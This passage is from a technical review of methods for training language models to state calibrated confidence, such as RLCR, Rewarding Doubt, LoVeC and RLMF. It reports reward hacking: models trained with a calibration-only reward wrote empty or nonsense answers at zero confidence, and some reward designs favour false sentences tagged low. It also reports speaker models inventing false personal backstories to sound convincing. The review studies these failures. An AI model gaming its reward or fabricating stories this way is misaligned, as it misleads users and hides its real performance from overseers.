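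The sample is small, however, and covers one model and one kind of question. The participants also received a scoring table that closely followed the training order, and instructions stressing that accepting a wrong answer was worse than rejecting a correct one, a warning ordinary users don't get. Some of the improvement may come from abstention rather than hedging, since the trained model abstained on a quarter of the test questions and a missing answer can't mislead anyone. Distinguishing the two effects would require separate human results for abstentions and hedged answers.

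The same uncertainty applies to the transfer results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Mistral's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Answering "I don't know" lowers informativeness, so the 9-point drop suggests that abstention explains only part of the 28-point gain in truthfulness. The rest could come from better answers or from more hedging on false ones.

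### Authority as a signal

LACIE trains a model to sound sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. In a blind check of 100 examples, the trained model hedged and abstained more on incorrect answers and gave slightly more details on correct ones. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that users may find this tone off-putting.

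A more serious problem than rudeness is that the speaker models often support an answer with an invented past, such as having read about the event at school. These stories are false even when the answer is right. But they convince the listener, so when the answer is correct, the preference order ranks the response among the best. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that LACIE does not address these falsehoods, and suggest penalising them in the preference data.

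Added details carry a related risk in long answers. An extra detail mainly signals confidence in a one-sentence reply to a trivia question, but in a biography it is another atomic claim that may be false. LACIE checks only the answer to the question, so a model trained this way on biographies could learn to surround a correct date of death with invented details. Readers also can't judge how sure the model is from an authoritative tone on a subject where training has not tied that tone to correct answers. A stated 90% can also be wrong there, but readers can compare it with how often the answers are correct.

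### How well a model can stand in for a reader

Both methods depend on a language model interpreting a hedge as a person would. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They showed 94 people and ten language models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thinks rain is. Seven of the ten models interpreted the expressions much as people did.

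The agreement weakened when the sentences contained facts that a model could check from memory. The models' readings of the same expression then depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that climate change is human-caused, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccination and autism.

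This bias weakens the training signal for expressing confidence accurately. If a simulated reader trusts a doubtful-sounding claim because its background knowledge confirms it, the speaker gets a good reward however it words the claim. Masking the answer is a sensible defence, but LACIE removes only the exact answer string, and surrounding details can still reveal it. Band and colleagues rely on an instruction to ignore background knowledge. Their small forecasting model is itself a version of Llama 2, with much the same knowledge as the model it judges.

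Simulated readers may also be too reasonable. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), language models seem to overestimate how rational users typically are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which instruction-tuned models imitate human users poorly, writing messages that are too predictable, cooperative and well structured. That work is about how people write to chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about how they read. But training against an attentive reader gives a speaker little incentive to learn wording that also works for someone skimming a page.

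Readers also differ in how they interpret the same phrase, and a single simulated reader doesn't capture this. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the confidence in a phrase such as "I believe" as a distribution over the probabilities that readers might plausibly infer from it. The method rewrites a finished answer so that its wording matches a calibrated confidence, without changing the model's weights. It improved calibration by up to 58% on familiar kinds of question. Such a distribution could also be used in a training reward, which would then favour phrases that most readers interpret alike.

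### A test of summaries without a reader's question

Summary distillation assumes that a model can learn to summarize, in one pass, the range of answers it would give over many attempts. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) test such summaries directly. They draw 50 answers from a model, then hide a word in another. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the first model's summary. If the summary is complete, the two sets of guesses should agree.

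This measure ranked a good summary above one that left out a few possibilities in 94% of cases, while a language model judge did so in 48%. By this measure, even advanced reasoning models did poorly at describing their own range of answers. Sampling several answers and summarising them worked well.

The result supports Band and colleagues' choice of training examples, which come from that kind of sampling. It also suggests a stricter test for the trained model. The model's reader ECE on TriviaQA equals that of the sampled summaries, but reader ECE covers only the top answer to a single question. A paragraph could score well on it while omitting most of the alternatives the model considers possible, or attaching arbitrary percentages to everything else it mentions.

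## Experiments with numerical confidence scored against the facts

Several methods need no simulated reader because they score the model's confidence, which it writes as a number, against a fact check. Like LoGU, they aim to show readers which claims may be wrong, whereas FactAlign aims to make the claims correct.

### Rewarding Doubt: one answer, one score

The simplest case is a short question with a single answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer TriviaQA questions and then rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They trained it by PPO with the log score as the reward. They divided the rating by ten to get the stated probability and kept it slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stayed finite. Training treats the answer as a fixed input and changes only the rating, so the model cannot learn to raise its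 reward by deliberately answering with nonsense and stating zero confidence.

| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted for a rating | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed at 63%. The probe is a separate classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Its good results suggest that the activations contained information about correctness that was missing from the untrained model's ratings. PPO-M, one of the two remedies by Leng and colleagues, had little effect here, probably because its labels record which answer was preferred, not which was correct.

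The method also worked on four other models, though less evenly. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B. On QAMPARI, where each question has several correct answers and the model rates its confidence in every answer it gives, training lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. AUROC rose only from 0.605 to 0.695, so the confidence ratings became much lower but not much better at identifying errors.

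### RLCR: training the answer and the number together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trains the answer and the stated confidence together with the RLCR reward, one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss of the confidence. The researchers applied GRPO to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. Each question requires two of these paragraphs, and in two-thirds of the training questions they removed one or both, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence from 0 to 1.

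A second model had the same kind of training with a reward for correct answers only:

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other tests: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
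| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With RLCR, accuracy was about one point lower on HotpotQA and about two points higher on the other tests. When models were trained on mathematics instead, accuracy was again nearly equal (72.7% against 72.9%) and RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but its accuracy on other subjects was 1.6 points lower. These differences are small enough that they can be read as no clear effect on accuracy.

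The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained on correctness, which was never trained to state a confidence, so the researchers obtained one by adding a sentence to the end of its answer. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty first hardly helped (ECE 0.34), while RLCR still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis. Prompting a model to reflect is evidently a poor substitute for training it on the confidence it states. The classifier is more competitive with RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires running a second large model.

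### When a calibration reward harms accuracy

The reward needs to include the point for a correct answer. Further training the correctness-trained model with the Brier reward alone reduced its accuracy to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated. Limiting the updates to the analysis and the confidence, much as Rewarding Doubt does, kept accuracy at 62.0% and gave an ECE of 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

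Another experiment replaced the Brier score with the log score but kept the point for correctness. Under that reward, a nonsense answer with zero confidence has a higher expected score than the best available answer if the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed the reply "−1" with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score chose that reply nearly every time, while the RLCR model, trained with the Brier score, kept guessing and got 34% right.

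The same log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% even though many training questions lacked the necessary evidence. The model probably tried deliberately nonsensical answers with zero confidence too rarely for training to reinforce them much.

Before RLCR on mathematics, one model went through supervised fine-tuning on 500 solutions with detailed analyses of uncertainty. The fine-tuning improved its calibration but lowered its accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

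Puri and colleagues extend RLCR so that the model gives several answers, each with its own confidence, such as tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. On medical diagnosis, a set of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate answers from ordinary RLCR. However, the diagnosis listed first was correct in only 43% of cases, versus 55% for ordinary RLCR.

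### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

The experiments above concern short answers, but *LoVeC* trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It to write a paragraph about a person, place or other subject and put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A false sentence with a low score counts as a success.

For evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and rates it from 0 (entirely false) to 10 (entirely correct), with 4 to 6 for a mixture. On 312 sentences, its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human raters. A drawback of this scale is that it makes a model's confidence tag of 5 ambiguous. The tag can mean that the whole sentence is as likely true as false, or that half of it is wrong. For example, "She died in Lyme Regis in 1852", written about Mary Anning, has the right place but the wrong year and might be rated 5. Only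 the first meaning matches the model's instructions, which are to state how certain it is that the sentence is correct.

LoVeC comes in two versions. The GRPO version rewards each tag by

$$r\;\propto\;1+\frac{f\log c+(1-f)\log(1-c)}{R_{\max}}$$

where *c* is the tag and *f* the fact-check rating, both divided by ten, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is a scaling constant. The reward for a paragraph is the average over its sentences. Since the formula is linear in *f*, the tag with the highest expected reward is the average rating for sentences of that kind. The published code then raises the reward to the power 1.5, so the rule is no longer exactly proper, but the distortion is small. If the fact check returns 10 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, a 6 still earns the most. A 10 becomes the best tag only when the chance exceeds about 98.5%.

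The code adds a bonus for true sentences, but it is too small to remove the incentive to write false ones. A plainly false sentence with a confidence tag of 0 gets a higher reward than any sentence with less than about a 95% chance of being true. The models did not learn to exploit this during training. Llama's average factual rating was 0.72 before training, 0.73 after GRPO and 0.74 after DPO, and its answers stayed the same length.

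The DPO version uses the pairs from the theory section, with fact-check ratings as the winning tags and random values as the losing ones. Both versions start with SFT on the winning answers to teach the model the format.

### DPO against GRPO

The experiments used two kinds of tagging. In *free* tagging, the model writes its own paragraph with tags. In *fixed* tagging, it adds tags to a paragraph written by the untrained model, so every method rates the same sentences and the comparison is fairer. The table gives ECE-M, a form of ECE for graded ratings. LUQ samples several answers and measures how much they agree. The models were trained on WildHallu but not on the other two datasets.

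| Model and test | LUQ | Fixed: SFT | GRPO | DPO | Free: SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WildHallu | 0.215 | 0.152 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| Llama, biographies | 0.295 | 0.258 | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.261 | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.232 | 0.259 | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.278 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Gemma, WildHallu | 0.163 | 0.122 | 0.056 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
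| Gemma, biographies | 0.155 | 0.251 | 0.111 | 0.073 | 0.178 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.151 | 0.326 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.263 | 0.089 | 0.082 |

GRPO and DPO beat LUQ everywhere, except that GRPO did not on Gemma's fixed PopQA texts. However, a model can have a low ECE-M even when its tags are barely related to which sentences are true. When prompted for tags, the untrained Llama had an ECE-M of 0.060 on the fixed WildHallu texts, close to DPO's 0.050, but the rank correlation between its tags and the truth of the sentences was only 0.09, compared with 0.60 after DPO.

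DPO has a lower ECE-M than GRPO in nine of the twelve comparisons, but it was trained on better ratings. Its ratings came from GPT-4o, which also graded the final tests. For GRPO, a frozen copy of the model itself rated the sentences, because calling GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much. When Llama rated its own sentences for DPO as well, DPO's ECE-M on WildHallu was 0.098 for fixed text and 0.078 for free text, compared with 0.025 and 0.082 for GRPO. With ratings of similar quality, GRPO was clearly better on fixed text and the two were about level on free text, at least for this model and dataset.

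The results do not exactly fit the prediction that DPO favours the most likely rating over the average one. SFT on the winning tags teaches the model how often each rating occurs, and DPO should then sharpen that distribution without moving its peak. Since LoVeC always outputs the most likely tag, SFT and DPO should produce the same tags, yet their ECE-M differs by a factor of three on Llama's fixed WildHallu texts. A plausible reason is that SFT mostly trains the model on the words of the answer, whereas the DPO pairs differ only in the tags. DPO may therefore have taught the model much better which sentences are doubtful.

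The results don't refute the prediction either. If the ratings for a given kind of sentence are close together, the most likely rating is near the average, and a model that tends to give that rating will look well calibrated. A fact check that only returned "true" or "false" would be a harder test.

An experiment with other GRPO rewards also shows how far real training is from the exact optimum. On the fixed WildHallu texts, Llama's ECE-M was 0.025 with the log reward, 0.087 with a squared-error reward and 0.108 with an absolute-error reward. The log reward's success seems more likely to come from its heavy penalty for confident mistakes than from its being a proper scoring rule, which is the explanation *LoVeC* gives. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, but it did only slightly better than absolute error, which is not.

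LoVeC is fast because it writes the answer and the tags in a single pass. On 792 questions, Gemma finished about 20 times faster with LoVeC than with LUQ. But LUQ's sampling still captures information that the tags miss. Averaging LUQ's scores with the DPO tags raised the rank correlation on Llama's biographies from 0.67 to 0.73, although the calibration error (ECE-M) also rose, from 0.061 to 0.180.

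### A final score or a marker during reasoning

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give a final confidence *p* after its answer and another to write the marker "uncertain" whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The final score comes too late to prevent a mistake, but a program can respond to the marker by looking up information before the model commits to an answer.

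The reward for the final score is 2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, which equals the RLCR reward. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Writing "36%" after every answer would have reduced that share to zero, so the Brier score is more informative. It fell to 0.166, below the 0.23 that a constant 36% would give, so the model learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

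For the marker, the four possible outcomes earn fixed points:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If an answer is correct with probability *p*, using the marker is advantageous when 3.5*p* is greater than 7*p* − 2, or when *p* is below 4/7 (about 57%). Like a LoGU hedge, the marker shows where the uncertainty is but not how great it is.

Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with an uncertainty marker rose from 38% to 59%. In a separate test, where a probe decided which markers should trigger a search, the system flagged 88% of the wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but most of this gain may come from formatting. Only 59% of the original model's responses ended with the required answer line, compared with nearly all of them after training. If responses without that line counted as wrong, accuracy among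 those that had it was about 30% before training and 29% after.

Guo and colleagues regard the two signals as complementary, which seems right. Their experiments don't show which is more accurate, because the rewards and the tests differ. They did find that training for the final score left the models' internal representations largely intact, while training for the marker changed the later layers considerably.

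### Clustering on a few values

A model can only learn from the confidence levels that it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, reports that three recent open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and rarely did so even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning does little to change this at first, because each update is proportional to how often the model writes a value:

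$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the probability of writing confidence level *i*, η<sub>i</sub> is the raw score behind that probability, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the level's expected reward, and *J* is the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.9 99% of the time and 0.3 the other 1%. With the Brier reward, the expected reward for writing 0.3 is 0.36 above the average, but the gradient for its raw score is less than 0.004 because that difference is multiplied by 0.01.

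When the researchers ran RLCR on Qwen3-8B, this clustering persisted. Accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower.

Other experiments produced more varied confidence scores. After RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B used the whole range from 0 to 1 on HotpotQA, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. Rewarding Doubt also spread out the scores of a model that had mostly rated its confidence 8 or higher. The starting model may explain the difference. In the RLCR paper's own experiment with Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 with a correctness reward to 0.23 with RLCR, compared with the 0.03 that RLCR reached with Qwen2.5-7B.

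The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the target confidence for an answer is halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own correctness. If 30% of the answers are right, a right one gets 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. The training set contains equally many examples of each target value, and the model imitates the reasoning only of correct answers. Results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics, were:

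| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other subjects: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Correctness reward only | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

CalibSFT also improved Rewarding Doubt and three other methods. But clustering evidently did not prevent all improvement, since RLCR without CalibSFT raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82.

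### Transfer to new subjects

In nearly all of these experiments, calibration is worse on subjects other than the training subject. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the six other tests. Training on trivia with Rewarding Doubt cut ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but left it at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA. The confidence ratings still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers on these two tests, but much less than on trivia (AUROC of 0.66 and 0.64, compared with 0.86).

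LoVeC transfers less well from paragraphs to short TriviaQA answers than its ECE suggests. The DPO version had an ECE of 0.069 and an AUROC of 0.71, well below the AUROC of 0.86 for Rewarding Doubt, which was trained on TriviaQA. *LoVeC* nevertheless describes the two methods' results as close. The version trained with SFT alone had the lowest ECE of the three, 0.020, but an AUROC of only 0.56.

Good calibration on a new subject can also be luck. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model trained only on correctness gave confidences of 85% to 100% on every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it got about 90% of those questions right.

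### Numbers or words

Numbers let a model express degrees of doubt, and readers can set their own threshold for accepting an answer. The pitfalls paper tested how much the fineness of the scale matters by running RLCR with different scales. On mathematics, AUROC was 0.74 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities in steps of 0.01. On other subjects, the three words had a lower ECE than the fine probabilities (0.24 against 0.33), though after CalibSFT the fine scale was better on both measures. More levels seem to help a model rank its answers, but they do not guarantee that its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

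A biography with a score after every sentence is clumsy to read. If a sentence gives a place and a year, a single score does not show which is in doubt, whereas a hedge can apply to the year alone. Because the scores have a fixed format, software could hide them or turn the low ones into hedges. None of these experiments tested whether people understand the scores or make better decisions with them. *LoVeC* leaves LoGU and linguistic calibration out of its comparisons because their wording is hard to score automatically.

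Two of the answers printed in LoVeC show that a low tag can flag an error, but that some errors get high tags. In a paragraph on stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disease, the model wrongly recommended antibiotics for an underlying infection and tagged that sentence 2. In a paragraph on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case about scientific testimony, it wrote that the ruling gave the job of assessing experts to a panel of scientific advisers, and tagged that sentence 8. The ruling gave that job to the trial judge, as the paragraph's last sentence correctly states with a tag of 10.

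## Experiments on faithfulness: does the wording match the model's own confidence?

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require the answer key or fact check needed to score a model's confidence against the facts, because the model's wording is compared with its own confidence. LoGU takes its hedging labels from a fact check, and FactAlign doesn't teach hedging. Several newer methods use the model's own confidence as the label.

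### Two scores for each sentence

Yona and colleagues estimate a model's own confidence from how often new answers contradict a claim, but their procedure assumes that every answer makes the same number of claims in the same order, which long answers rarely do. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version, in which a judge model compares each sentence with the whole of each new answer. The judge scores agreement as 0, contradiction as 1, and neither as 0.5. The confidence in the sentence is one minus the average score.

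The value of 0.5 can misstate the model's confidence in long answers. Suppose one biography of Mary Anning mentions her dog, Tray, and the twenty new biographies do not. The sentence about Tray then gets a confidence of 0.5, even if the model would name the dog correctly every time it was asked.

A second judge rates the sentence's decisiveness. In the scored examples in its prompt, a sentence with "probably" gets 0.789, one that calls the odds "about even" gets 0.506, and a flat statement gets 1. "Not enough information" also gets 1, so a model that abstained every time would count as perfectly faithful.

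### The cMFG measure

Take two flat sentences from the Anning biography and suppose that every new answer either agrees with them or contradicts them:

| Sentence | Decisiveness | New answers that contradict it | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Lyme Regis. | 1 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Her father was a fisherman. | 1 | 14 of 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Faithfulness is one minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, so the two sentences average 0.65. If a model gives 100 one-sentence answers, 90 like the first and 10 like the second, their average faithfulness is 0.93, even though the model never hedges. A simple average therefore gives a model a high score mostly for having easy questions.

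Yona and colleagues therefore average over levels of confidence instead of over answers:

$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim U[0,1]}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{faithfulness}(R)\,\big|\,\mathrm{conf}(R)=c\bigr]\Bigr]$$

To compute the score, one groups the responses *R* by the model's own confidence *c*, averages the faithfulness at each confidence level, and then averages those results, giving every level equal weight. The example has only two levels, and its score is 0.65. If the model wrote "may have been a fisherman" and the judge gave that a decisiveness of 0.5, the second level would rise to 0.8 and the overall score to 0.90.

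In practice, researchers use ten bins of equal width, some of which may be empty. Liu and colleagues propose a variant, cMFG\*, that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, weights each bin by its width, and ignores confidence levels that the model never reaches. The change can be large, as with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 0.54 on cMFG and 0.70 on cMFG\*.

A score of 0.7 does not prove that a model's wording follows its confidence. Liu and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for constant or random wording, which is right for a model that always sounds certain. But if a model gave every one-sentence answer a decisiveness of 0.5, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. It would score 0.75, even though its wording told the reader nothing about how confident it was. On cMFG\* it could score even higher if its confidence covered a narrow range.

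### How models use hedges

A low cMFG may simply mean that a model uses words differently from people. For example, its confidence might always be 0.8 when it says "possibly", which readers could learn. To test this, Liu and Cohan compared the average confidence behind each hedge across 11 datasets. The ranking of hedges looked stable, with a rank correlation between datasets of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B.

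However, these correlations included "no hedge" as one of the hedges. Without it, they fell to 0.39 and 0.27. These models distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but much less reliably between one hedge and another. Average confidence also varied little from hedge to hedge. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Larger models used each hedge more consistently but did not separate the hedges better.

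### How faithful reasoning models are

A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers, and a newly sampled chain may have no step comparable to a given step in the original. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the prompt and all earlier steps fixed, sample ten continuations, and count how many agree with the original step. They also use two confidence estimates that need no resampling. DeepConf is computed from token probabilities, and RCC combines them with the model's internal activations.

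The experiments covered seven models on up to five datasets of mathematics, science, law and other reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the average cMFG\* was 0.77 with RCC, 0.78 with DeepConf and 0.66 with resampling. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67. A model that used the same wording from the middle of the scale for every answer could score as well.

The correlations between decisiveness and confidence are more informative. Across whole chains of reasoning, the rank correlation was 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with resampling, so whether the wording carries any information about the model's confidence depends on which estimate you trust. DeepConf's scale is somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers divide an average of log-probabilities by 8 and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Dividing by another number would change the faithfulness scores but hardly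 affect the correlation.

Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. On graduate-level questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its RCC confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its cMFG\* fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5-7B changed in the same way, with its cMFG\* falling from 0.88 to 0.64. The models had picked up the hesitations and self-corrections in the training text without becoming less confident as measured by RCC. Supervised fine-tuning on hedged answers carries the same risk, since a model can learn to sound doubtful as a style.

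### Prompting with MetaFaith

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* tells a model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning good awareness of its own thinking, and asks it to hedge when it is uncertain. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this raised the cMFG\* of four small models from 0.52–0.60 to 0.62–0.67, but lowered their accuracy by three or four percentage points.

The prompt works less well elsewhere. Gani and colleagues found that similar prompts left the cMFG\* of reasoning models almost unchanged, although accuracy improved. Liu and Cohan found that such a prompt made the hedges harder to tell apart. For Llama3.1-8B, the spread of the hedges' average confidences fell from 29% to 13% of the mean.

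### RLMF: a reward for matching the samples

Liu and colleagues' own method, *reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback* (RLMF), trains a model to write a confidence score from 0.00 to 1.00 after every sentence. It uses GRPO with 32 sampled answers per question. For an answer with *N* sentences, let *c<sub>i</sub>* be the stated score for sentence *i* and *g<sub>i</sub>* the confidence estimated from samples. The main reward is

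$$r_{\text{faith}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\bigr]$$

The faithfulness reward has a weight of 12. Four other rewards encourage factual calibration (weight 1), correct answers (weight 1) and the right format (two rewards, weight 3 each).

These weights largely settle any conflict between the two kinds of calibration. The factual reward is 1 minus the Brier loss of the average stated score. For a one-sentence answer that is true with probability *p*, the two calibration rewards together are highest at

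$$c=\frac{12g+p}{13}$$

(This calculation is not in the paper.) If the model repeated a false claim in every sample (*g* = 1) but could detect that the claim was false (*p* = 0), the best score to state would still be 0.92.

### Scaling the learning signal by self-judgement

The new idea in RLMF is to reward a model for knowing how faithful it has been. After each answer, the model gets a second prompt asking how likely it is that its stated confidence matches its true confidence. Call the reply *F*<sub>pred</sub>. The actual result, *F*<sub>gold</sub>, is the share of sentences whose stated score is within 0.10 of the sampled confidence. The quality of the self-judgement is

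$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

In RLMF, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. If an answer is more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose that part is 0.5 and every sentence is within the tolerance, so *F*<sub>gold</sub> = 1. A prediction of 0.9 gives *Z* = 0.99 and raises that part to about 1.0, while a prediction of 0.2 gives *Z* = 0.36 and raises it only to 0.68. RLMF doesn't scale the advantage of less faithful answers, so a model gains nothing by giving an unfaithful answer and correctly predicting a low score for it.

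The multiplier is never below 1, so it also strengthens the learning signal from faithful answers even when the self-judgement is poor. A run that multiplied every above-average advantage by the same constant would help show whether self-judgement itself helps, but Liu and colleagues do not report one. They did try multipliers of 2 + *Z* and 4 + *Z*, which gave worse results, so more amplification is not always better.

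RLMF also uses self-judgement to select its training data. The model rates the faithfulness of its answers to questions from PopQA, a dataset about people and works. Training then uses the 1,000 questions whose answers were rated highest and the 1,000 whose answers were rated lowest.

### Results on ten tasks

The table gives the average cMFG\* over ten tasks, including trivia, science and mathematics. "FUT" is the method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, which uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT). "Standard RL" is RLMF without the multiplier.

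| Model | Untrained | MetaFaith prompt | FUT | Standard RL | RLMF: scores | RLMF: rewritten as hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

RLMF scores highest for every model, and it exceeds the 0.75 that constant wording can achieve. With the *MetaFaith* prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61.

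Liu and colleagues report a gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning (RL). The 63% gain is for Qwen3-8B, which standard RL left slightly less faithful than before training. The gain for the other three models is about 9%.

The SFT stage weakens the evidence that the skill transfers to new subjects. Although the reinforcement learning used only PopQA, each model was first trained on about 1,800 of its own answers from all ten test tasks, with the sampled confidence written after every sentence. Without SFT, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.69, only slightly above FUT's 0.67, and FUT trained only on PopQA. Llama3.1-8B's average fell much less when SFT was removed.

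### What the ablations show

For Llama3.1-8B, adding the multiplier to standard RL raised cMFG\* from 0.77 to 0.84. Choosing the training questions at random instead of by self-rating lowered it to 0.78. The multiplier and the selection by self-rating therefore each seem to add about 0.06 or 0.07 when the other is present.

But arbitrary details changed the result by as much or more. Replacing the squared difference in *Z* with the plain difference gave a score of 0.77, while raising the difference to the three-quarter power gave 0.62 and taking its square root gave 0.74. Because the three-quarter power lies between the other two, its lower score suggests considerable variation from run to run. Tightening the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered the score to 0.74. Liu and colleagues compared many settings on the same ten tasks that supply the headline results, and the published settings were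 the best. Some of the advantage over standard RL may be due to that selection.

### Another model writes the hedges

The model trained with RLMF writes sentences with numerical confidence scores and no hedges. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer. For each sentence, it receives up to 20 hedges that people in earlier surveys had rated close to the stated score, along with instructions about style and audience. Results were similar when GPT-5 Mini or Qwen3-8B did the rewriting.

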